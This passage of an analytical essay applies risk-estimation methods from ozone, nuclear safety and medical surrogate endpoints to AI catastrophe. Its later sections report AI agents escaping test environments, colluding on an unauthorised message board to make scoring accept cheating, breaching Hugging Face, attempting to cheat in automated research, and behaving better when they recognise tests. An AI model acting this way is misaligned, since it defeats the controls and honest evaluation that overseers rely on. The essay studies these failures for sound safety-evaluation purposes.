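Ord and colleagues recommend several checks that they think could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. If a model also predicts smaller, more common disasters, researchers should compare those predictions with the historical record. Other people should repeat the calculations, preferably using different theories and models. One team should try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to show that the danger is real, and the two should then criticise each other's work.

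### Conditions for a credible simulation

The ozone case suggests three tests for a simulated counterfactual. First, scientists should understand the mechanism well enough to break it into steps, and should have measured each step on events that happen often. Second, the simulated world should stay within the range of those measurements, or the evaluator should at least mark where it leaves that range, as the EPA does. Third, the model should make some observable predictions that a wrong model would probably get wrong. The melanoma comparison fails the last test because the prediction would have been almost the same without any ozone depletion.

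The evaluator also needs a defensible account of what people would have done without the programme. For the Montreal Protocol, this is probably the weakest part of the simulation, and better modelling of the chemistry would not improve it.

Asteroid impact meets these conditions because astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and use well-tested laws of gravity to calculate where it would have gone if nobody had deflected it.

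### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. There is no accepted model of how much this research reduces the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose that a new training method reduces how often an AI system deceives its testers from 4% of trials to 1%. To estimate the averted burden, an evaluator needs something like the dose-response relation for skin cancer. She might guess that the probability of catastrophe is proportional to the deception rate raised to the power b. If b is 1, the method removes 75% of the risk. If b is 0.2, about the value for cataracts, it removes 24%, and if b is 2.8, the highest value for skin cancer, it removes 98%. If the baseline risk is 10% and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the averted burden ranges from about 190 million to 780 million expected deaths.

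Ozone researchers could estimate b because millions of people had already received different doses of UV and some of them had developed cancer. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no data on how the risk of one changes with the rate of deception. They can run experiments on today's systems, much as cancer researchers used mice. But cancer researchers could adjust their results for differences between mice and humans in skin thickness and the number of hair follicles. Nobody knows the equivalent adjustment for an AI system far more capable than any that exists.

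Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A lower deception rate might mean that the system has become more honest, or better at hiding its deception from testers. In the second case, the risk could rise while the measured rate falls. Ozone researchers never had this problem, because chlorine reacts with ozone the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

Companies might also release an AI system sooner, or give it more power, because it did well in tests. A model would have to predict both their decisions and the system's behaviour. The dispute over what governments would have done about CFCs shows how hard such decisions are to work out, even with decades of hindsight.

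Some models of AI catastrophe include steps like these. But their builders have to ask experts for the most important numbers, so the results depend mainly on the experts' judgement.

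## Event trees and near misses

American nuclear engineers of the early 1970s also had to estimate the probability of a meltdown without past cases to count, because no large American power reactor had melted down. But pumps, valves and backup generators failed fairly often, and the engineers knew roughly at what rates. If a meltdown required several of these failures together, they could estimate its probability from those rates.

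The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether the safeguard works. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on the steps before.

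A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose that emergency cooling fails if two pumps both break, or if somebody has left a shared valve closed. If each pump independently fails once in 100 attempts, and the valve is closed once in 1,000, the chance that cooling fails is about 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011. Nearly all of this comes from the valve, so a third pump would do little to reduce the risk.

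### A five-step example

Suppose an evaluator splits a scenario in which an AI system kills everyone into five steps and gives each step a probability. The first probability is for a single year, and each later one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Has anyone seen it happen? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks a rule to finish its task | Yes | 0.5 |
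| It gets out of its test environment | Yes | 0.2 |
| It reaches other organisations' systems before anyone stops it | Yes | 0.1 |
| People cannot shut it out of those systems | No | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| The damage spreads until it kills everyone | No | 0.01 to 0.5 |

The values for the three observed steps multiply to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the two unseen steps each have a probability of 0.01, the total is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million a year. If they each have a probability of 0.5, the total is 2.5 × 10⁻³, or one in 400 a year. The highest estimate is 2,500 times the lowest, and the entire difference comes from the two unseen steps.

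The observed steps limit the probability of this path to at most 0.01 a year, because the probability of the unseen steps can't exceed 1. But measuring the observed steps more precisely would not narrow the range. If their probabilities turned out to multiply to 0.02, both ends of the range would double, and the highest estimate would still be 2,500 times the lowest.

Now suppose that a programme improves monitoring, so that the chance of an escaped agent reaching other organisations falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Let q be the product of the two unseen steps. Then:

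risk with the programme / risk without it = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × q) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × q) = 0.5

The q cancels, so the programme halves the risk whatever the unseen probabilities are. But the absolute reduction could be anywhere from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the programme averts between 4,000 and 10 million expected deaths a year.

An evaluator can measure the relative reduction with ordinary methods because this step towards the catastrophe has a comparison group, which the catastrophe itself lacks. If monitors miss 100 of 1,000 escapes in test runs with the old system and 50 of 1,000 with the new one, the reduction is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 64%.

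That is enough to choose between programmes that work on the same path. If they cost the same, a programme that halves the probability of one step is better than one that cuts the probability of another by 30%, and doing both would leave 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, of the risk. To choose between AI monitoring and malaria drugs, the funder also needs to know how many deaths each would avert.

### Dependent steps

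The unknown steps cancel only if the programme leaves their probabilities unchanged. Suppose that 100 agents get past the old monitors, of which 50 are crude and 50 are highly capable, and that only the capable ones could prevent people from shutting them out. A new monitor catches all 50 crude agents and none of the capable ones. Half as many agents now get through, but the risk of catastrophe does not change, because an agent that gets through is now twice as likely to complete the next step.

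If the new monitor had caught the 50 capable agents instead, it would have removed the entire risk, and the measured improvement would have been the same. Halving the rate of one observed step can therefore cut the risk by anywhere from 0% to 100%. The evaluator can partly guard against this problem by measuring the improvement separately for the most capable agents, since they are the most likely to go further.

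The total also depends on whether the failures are independent. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in 100 if they are independent, but one time in ten if the same weakness causes both failures. Jackson and colleagues give the example of an AI model that is good at writing malicious software, which is probably also good at evading detection. They say that most current AI risk models assume independence and that modellers can rarely justify this. Checking the assumption takes a lot of work, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45.

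### Missing pathways

The programme halves the risk along one path, but other paths may lead to the same catastrophe. If those paths together are as likely as the modelled one, halving the modelled path's risk removes a quarter of the total risk. If they are nine times as likely, it removes 5%. The absolute reduction is the same in both cases, provided the programme does not affect the other paths. An evaluator therefore has to account for the unseen steps to calculate the absolute reduction, and needs a complete list of paths to calculate the relative reduction in total risk.

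Complete lists are hard to obtain. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) divides the routes to nuclear war into seven classes, including attacks to prevent a future threat, accidental launches, and actions based on false information. The report says that even these classes do not cover everything. A second report, published under the same title in 2024, says that a reliable analysis must in principle describe every way of getting from the present situation to the outcome.

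Modellers sometimes add a "leak" term to cover the paths they have left out. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. They acknowledge that they may have missed some paths and that their selection favours kinds of attack that have been common in the past. They think this is acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over so short a period. This justification is much weaker for an unprecedented catastrophe.

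At a workshop Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants pointed out that a model covering only some of the paths gives a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing two fixes on a path that everyone agrees is important, but not for showing that a system is safe.

### Adversaries and agents that adapt

Unlike a mechanical fault, an attacker may respond to a safeguard by trying another route. Suppose an attacker has two routes, with success rates of 1% and 0.8%, and chooses the better one. Closing that route completely reduces the risk by only 20%, from 1% to 0.8%, because the attacker switches to the other. An estimate that ignored the switch would put the reduction at 100%.

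An AI agent with a goal can behave the same way. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) treats escape as a result of the agent's search for a better score, unlike the random failure of a component. If engineers block the route an agent used and repeat the test, they may measure a large improvement that disappears when the agent has time to find another route. A better test gives the agent that time and counts every route it finds.

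Defenders also adapt, which can lower the risk. Jackson and colleagues complain that most current models cover only one likely attack against one fixed defence, while in a real attack the two sides keep responding to each other. Modellers could include those responses, but each one adds more numbers to estimate.

### The later record of nuclear reactors

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, experts who reviewed the study for the NRC concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The following year, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

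American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). At a rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts is 0.25 and the chance of at least one is 22%, so one accident is no great surprise. But one accident is also consistent with any rate between about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 900 per reactor-year.

Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to expect one core melt at the study's rate. The three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, wrecked five cores. If accidents were independent and one was expected, the chance of three or more would be 8%. The three Fukushima melts should count as one accident because a single tsunami knocked out the power supply at all three reactors. Counting them separately would wrongly lower the chance to 0.4%. Chernobyl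 is not a fair test of the study, which examined only two American reactors, because its Soviet design was very different. Counting partial melts at smaller early reactors would make the record look worse.

Overall, the study seems to have been too optimistic by a factor of perhaps three to five. That is good accuracy for an estimate of something that had hardly ever happened, and an evaluator of AI safety would be glad to match it. But the engineers had failure records for most of the parts, and checking their estimate even this roughly still took decades of operating hundreds of reactors.

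### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

The NRC learns about safety from precursors, real events that completed some but not all of the steps towards core damage. It looks for them through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979. Analysts enter what happened into the plant's event tree as a certainty and leave the other safeguards at their usual failure rates. They then calculate the probability of core damage from that point, known as the conditional core-damage probability.

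Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. If the other generator fails to start 2% of the time, and operators then fail to restore power soon enough 1% of the time, the score is 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

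In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. The lining held and there was no accident. Because the hole was a lasting fault and not a single event, NRC analysts scored it by how much it increased the probability of core damage, which they put at about 6 in 1,000. By that estimate, about one in 170 plants with the same fault would have suffered core damage.

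Scores like these let an evaluator credit a safety programme long before accident records could show whether it worked. If a fleet of reactors has ten precursors a year with an average score of 1 in 10,000, they add up to an expected 0.001 core-damage accidents a year. A maintenance programme that prevents half of the precursors averts an expected 0.0005 accidents a year. The evaluator can count the precursors after a few years to check whether they fell. The method depends on knowing how often the remaining safeguards fail, which the NRC knows because plants regularly test their generators and valves.

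### Applying the method to nuclear war

Analysts can draw an event tree for nuclear war too, but they have far fewer measurements to put in it. The National Academies committee found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer only limited information about how likely a war with modern weapons is, or what it would do. For some parts of the problem, analysts often have only expert judgement. Given the uncertainties, the committee thought it unclear whether an overall risk estimate would be useful to policymakers.

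It was more positive about narrower questions, such as the chance that a certain model of detector at a border crossing will detect a given amount of radiation. Officials can test a detector thousands of times. If a better model raises the detection rate from 50% to 75%, it halves the chance that a smuggler gets through with a bomb's worth of material, even though nobody knows how many smugglers will try. This is the same cancellation as in the five-step example, and it has the same weakness, because the smuggler may choose a crossing without a detector. In its later report, the committee noted more generally that reducing a country's vulnerabilities can change what its adversaries do.

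Experience helps less with nuclear smuggling than with other kinds of smuggling. According to the National Academies, drug markets involve thousands of transactions over many years, so police and criminals can both learn what works. Sellers with material suitable for a nuclear weapon are rare, and so are real buyers.

### False alarms and two ways to read them

In November 1979, computers at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the warning sensors directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

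These are the best-known precursors of nuclear war. Some people conclude from them that the world survived by luck, while others conclude that the safeguards worked and that it is hard to start a nuclear war by mistake. The details of each case can favour one reading. Checking a warning against other sensors was part of the American system, and it would probably have worked whoever was on duty. The outcome of the Soviet alarm depended more on Petrov, and another officer might have reported an attack.

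There are too few cases to tell how likely such an alarm is to lead to a launch. If there had been five alarms as serious as these and none had led to a launch, the probability could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, or it could be close to zero.

Attributing a near miss to luck or safeguards is a claim about the later steps in the event tree, while the alarm itself is evidence about how often an earlier step occurs. Suppose an evaluator expects one serious false alarm every 100 years and thinks 10% of such alarms would lead to war, which makes the risk 0.1% a year. She then learns of two such alarms in the last 40 years and raises her estimate to five per 100 years. If her 10% carries the same weight as having seen one war in ten alarms, adding two alarms without a war lowers it to 1 in 12, or 8.3%. The risk is now 0.05 × 0.083, or about 0.42% a year, about four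 times as high as before, even though neither alarm led to war.

If she had already expected five alarms per 100 years, the same two cases would have lowered her estimate from 0.5% to 0.42%. Whether a near miss is good or bad news therefore depends on how surprising it was that events got so far. The 2024 National Academies report adds that an analyst who revises a probability after a false alarm must also allow for the opposite error, in which a warning system misses a real attack. A programme that makes officers quicker to dismiss alarms reduces the risk of acting on a false one but increases the risk of missing a real attack.

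Precursors include accidents and security breaches as well as false alarms. According to the National Academies, a technical malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan in March 2022. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three layers of alarmed fencing at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached a building that holds enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. They hammered on the walls and sang peace songs until a single guard came. A combination of new and old alarm systems had been producing about ten times as many false alarms as before. The break-in was strong evidence that the fences and alarms did not work, but it gave no evidence about whether a team of thieves could have broken into the building, because the protesters never tried.

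### Near misses and complacency

People tend to see near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission who had cut corners because of time pressure. Some read that the mission had gone well, and others that it had failed because of a design flaw. A third group read that the flaw had caused a problem, but that the spacecraft had survived because it happened to be in the right position relative to the sun. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the failure, although he had made the same decisions each time.

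In another experiment, participants controlling a Mars rover had to decide whether to drive it through bad weather. Those who knew that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to take the risk. They had been told the probability of damage, so a few safe drives should have made little difference to their decision.

In a later paper with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who think about a hurricane that missed their house tend to feel safer and take fewer precautions. They become more cautious if the description of the near miss draws attention to how close the damage came, for example by mentioning a tree that fell just beside the house.

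This is a problem for anyone who judges a safety programme by whether people feel safe, and it can also weaken the programme itself. An organisation that treats every near miss as proof that its safeguards work may relax the one that prevented an accident, making the later steps more likely. The NRC's scoring is a partial remedy because it gives Davis-Besse a score that does not depend on whether an accident followed. No comparable scoring exists for nuclear command or AI.

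### Quantitative models of AI risk

AI companies usually decide which precautions to take by testing what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, because it leaves out who would use the capability, against whom, and what would happen next. Event trees are one way to fill in those steps.

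The most detailed attempt so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack by criminals and states that use AI. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success comes from a chain of steps in a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

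The model multiplies its four factors, so small changes compound. If AI raises each factor by 20%, expected damage roughly doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The team estimated that the AI systems available at the time increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained all seven increases.

Cyberattacks have precedents, so the team could draw on case studies and threat reports for the baseline. They still needed experts, or language models standing in for them, to estimate how much AI changes each factor, and they advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain how observed data could prove them wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the yearly figures don't change, somebody should review the model.

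Ozer and colleagues modelled something closer to the five-step example. In their chain, an agent cheats to improve its score, escapes, gains usable access to other systems, keeps that access, and avoids detection. They chose every input by judgement and ran 100,000 simulations for each level of protection.

| Protection | Simulated runs that ended in an outside incident | Reduction from weak controls |
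|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 2.50% | – |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.87% | 25% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.09% | 56% |
| All four controls strong | 0.30% | 88% |

They say nobody can check the percentages in the middle column, because there is no real-world frequency to compare them with. To test the relative reductions, they varied every coefficient in the model 300 times, by up to 25% in either direction. Strengthening all the controls always gave the lowest risk, reducing it by 74% to 98%.

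A 74% reduction leaves 26% of the risk and a 98% reduction leaves 2%, so the remaining risk differs by more than a factor of ten. All 300 versions also have the same five steps, and all assume that stronger controls help. The exercise shows that the ranking does not depend on the exact coefficients, but it can't show that the chain has the right steps or that a real agent would fail to find a way around it.

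Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models with different structures. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but rank two precautions in the same order, and the shared ranking may matter more to a decision-maker than an accurate total. I think that is right when the models are independent. If they all rely on the same experts or leave out the same pathway, their agreement adds little evidence, and Murray and colleagues concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

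### The Hugging Face incident as a precursor

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to cut them off from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

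Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out how a group of AI agents had behaved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes in his summary of the report that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. They spent days working together on ways to make the scoring system accept their cheating.

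CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the breach emerged more than two months before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The outside investigators could say little about that period because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

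Hugging Face eventually disabled the affected service and removed the agents' access. An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal from the incident about some steps in the five-step example, but almost nothing about the others.

| Step | Evidence from the incident |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks a rule | Many agents did, in one set of tests |
| It gets out of its test environment | It happened, with reduced safeguards |
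| It reaches other organisations before anyone stops it | It happened, after OpenAI failed to act on warnings |
| People cannot shut it out | In this case, Hugging Face could |
| The damage spreads until it kills everyone | None |

Someone who had put the combined probability of the observed steps at 0.01 a year should raise it after an incident like this. If she raises it to 0.1, the total becomes 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻². Both ends of the range are ten times higher, but they still differ by a factor of 2,500, so the estimate is higher but no more precise.

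Hugging Face's success in removing the agents is a single trial of the step where people try to shut them out. One success is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The 1,200 agents don't count as 1,200 trials, because they shared information and were responding to the same tests. It is also unclear whether they were doing everything they could to keep their access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether an agent would have done something more severe in different circumstances. If an agent would have, the removal would look much more like luck.

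OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the escape is weaker evidence about those products than about tests with reduced safeguards. Independent researchers could check part of OpenAI's claim by running the recorded activity through the safeguards to see whether they detect it. However, the agents might have acted differently if those safeguards had been active during the task.

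An analyst who scored the incident as the NRC scored Davis-Besse would treat the observed steps as certain and multiply the probabilities of the other two, which in the example gives anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4. At the bottom of that range, the incident would be a minor precursor by the NRC's standards, and at the top it would score about 40 times as high as Davis-Besse. The NRC can give one number because it has tested the remaining safeguards, but nobody has tested the last two steps here.

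Incident reports would still be useful without a score. If companies published every escape, including the ones they stopped early, evaluators could measure how often agents complete each observed step and whether new precautions reduce it. Jackson and colleagues say that near misses and precursors in AI are not currently well documented. Reports would also have to include the number of tests, since a company that runs ten times as many tests will probably see more escapes even if its agents are safer.

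None of this would show what happens after the observed steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that evidence for one step in a chain does not support the whole chain. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why people would fail to intervene, and why nobody would survive or recover even though populations are spread around the world and live in very different conditions. They also describe a path that the five-step example leaves out, in which people gradually hand over authority to AI systems until they can't take it back. Better containment would have no effect on that path, because no agent would need to escape.

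Researchers could test the step of shutting out an agent by building an isolated copy of a company's network, letting an agent take it over, and timing how long defenders take to remove the agent. They could then replace that step's range of 0.01 to 0.5 with a measured one. If the range narrowed to 0.05 to 0.1, the highest estimate of the total would be 100 times the lowest instead of 2,500 times. The rest of the uncertainty would come from the final step, which nobody can test.

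## Experiments on substitute outcomes

When an outcome is slow or rare, researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, something else that they expect to predict it. For example, a heart drug trial that measures blood pressure instead of counting deaths needs fewer patients and finishes sooner. Between 17% and 78% of medical trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition, according to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*.

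Alignment researchers can't count AI catastrophes, so they count how often current models lie, break rules or give harmful answers. To credit the researchers with averted burden, an evaluator has to know how well those counts predict a catastrophe.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates in 1989. If a trial tests whether a treatment changes the surrogate, that should also be a valid test of whether the treatment changes the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain what this requires. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. In simplified form, the second requirement is

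P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate reading, learning whether she took the drug should not change their estimate of her chance of dying.

Suppose 4% of heart patients with irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 1% of those with regular ones. A drug makes the heartbeat regular in 80% of the irregular group. If Prentice's criterion holds, deaths in that group fall from 40 per 1,000 to 16, because 200 patients still face a 4% risk and 800 now face 1%. But if the drug is also toxic and adds 6 percentage points to each patient's risk, 76 per 1,000 die, even though the heartbeat readings are the same.

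In the toxic case, patients on the drug with regular heartbeats still do better than those with irregular ones (7% die instead of 10%). The surrogate predicts who will die but is useless for deciding whether to take the drug. Fleming and DeMets (1996) write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They add that researchers can usually check the correlation easily, but not whether the surrogate captures the whole effect.

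### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra, out-of-rhythm heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Fleming and DeMets put the increase in their risk of cardiac death at almost fourfold. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. American regulators approved them for patients with severe arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them, although no trial had shown that they prevented deaths. In *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), Michael Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health recalls that many doctors thought the drugs so obviously worked that a trial would be unethical.

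The trial the sceptics wanted went ahead anyway. The investigators first gave 2,309 patients the drugs to see whether their extra heartbeats went away, which happened in 1,727 of them, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). For the main part of the trial, the investigators randomly assigned only those 1,727 to a drug or a placebo, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate outcome in every participant.

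| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia deaths and cardiac arrests, first report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, first report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. According to the final figures reported in Journal Watch, the drugs more than doubled the death rate over an average of ten months, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

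An evaluator who relied on the surrogate would have got the sign of the effect wrong. Of every 1,000 patients on placebo, 35 died. If suppressing the extra beats had lowered patients' risk to that of people who never had them, the drugs would have prevented up to three-quarters of those deaths, or about 26 per 1,000 patients. The drugs instead caused about 48 additional deaths per 1,000.

The heart monitors' readings were accurate, so better monitors would not have helped. The investigators found the problem by counting deaths in a large enough group of patients. By the formula used earlier for identical worlds, a trial needs about 370 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. To validate a surrogate for a global catastrophe in the same way, researchers would need hundreds of worlds, and the catastrophe would have to occur in some of them.

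### Validation across many trials

A surrogate outcome can work for one treatment and fail for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of treatments that lower cholesterol. On average, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%. A later trial of a different drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

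For this reason, statisticians prefer to validate a surrogate across many trials. As Weir and Taylor describe, they compare each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the final outcome, and calculate how much of the variation in the effects on the final outcome can be explained by the effects on the surrogate. For AI catastrophes, researchers can measure effects on a surrogate, such as how much a training method reduces lying, but they have no measurements of effects on the final outcome.

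Fleming and DeMets list four reasons why a surrogate can fail, although they admit that doctors can usually only speculate about which one applies. All four could also apply in alignment research. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Reason for failure | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|
| The surrogate is not part of the process that causes the harm | Models flatter users less, but flattery would never have led to a catastrophe |
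| The harm has several causes, and the treatment affects only one | Models stop lying, but people hand over control to systems that never needed to lie |
| The treatment helps in a way the surrogate does not measure | Better monitoring stops escaped agents, while the model's test scores stay the same |
| The treatment has effects of its own | Training against visible deception makes a model better at hiding it |

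In the third case, the evaluator gives the treatment too little credit. The fourth is the most dangerous because the surrogate improves while the risk rises. Fleming and DeMets also call it the most important of the four in medicine.

### Ten failures in present models

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents can find training methods that reduce ten known failures in AI models. The failures were deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

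For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and got a score from a separate program. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

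The score came from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure. On each benchmark it measured

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model is honest in 40% of test cases before training and 91% afterwards, the method has closed 85% of the gap to complete honesty. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed together before taking a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not score well by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

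The agents succeeded on all ten failures. In every case, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced almost all the failures in Petri, a tool that plays out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

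Chen and colleagues also caught 39 attempts by agents to cheat among 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

The experiment is strong evidence that agents can reduce failures that people already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about catastrophes. The unseen benchmark and the Petri conversations are surrogates too, so agreement among them adds little evidence about catastrophes themselves. In a revised version with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are "only proxies for deployment misalignment". They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a company might well do before releasing a model.

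When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. Optimising for several different benchmarks together worked much better. An evaluator should therefore give little credit for progress on a single surrogate test, particularly if the researchers were training against it.

### Safety scores and general capability

Safety scores can also rise without any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores across dozens of language models and found that many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) still counts this among the main weaknesses of such benchmarks.

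An averted-burden estimate overstates an intervention's effect if its counterfactual leaves out improvement that would have happened anyway. Suppose a model scores 60% on honesty and its successor scores 80%, but the successor would have scored 78% without any safety research, because it is more capable. An evaluator who credits safety research with all 20 points overstates its effect tenfold. The greater capability may also have made the successor more dangerous.

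Chen and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they compare the same model before and after a short training run. They also reject any method that clearly lowers the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, since a model could look safe merely by becoming worse at everything.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to rely less on benchmarks and run more experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they have to use a harmless substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a substitute only if it predicts performance on other, similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. Meeting this standard would provide real validation, which most safety benchmarks lack, but researchers would still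 have to assume that the relationship extends to the dangerous task.

### Evaluation awareness

An AI model may behave better because it recognises a test, whereas people taking a heart drug can't choose to change their heart rhythm. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In OpenAI's o3 model, the training cut the rate of such behaviour from 13% to 0.4%. But models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and in one training run the rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers found evidence that the awareness itself made the models behave better.

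Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of cases when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. The measured rate is 9.8% if it recognises 2% of tests, and 7.9% if it recognises 20.6%. The failure seems 19% rarer in the second case, but the model behaves exactly as before whenever it thinks the situation is real. This violates Prentice's criterion, because two models with the same test score can pose different risks in use if one is better at recognising tests.

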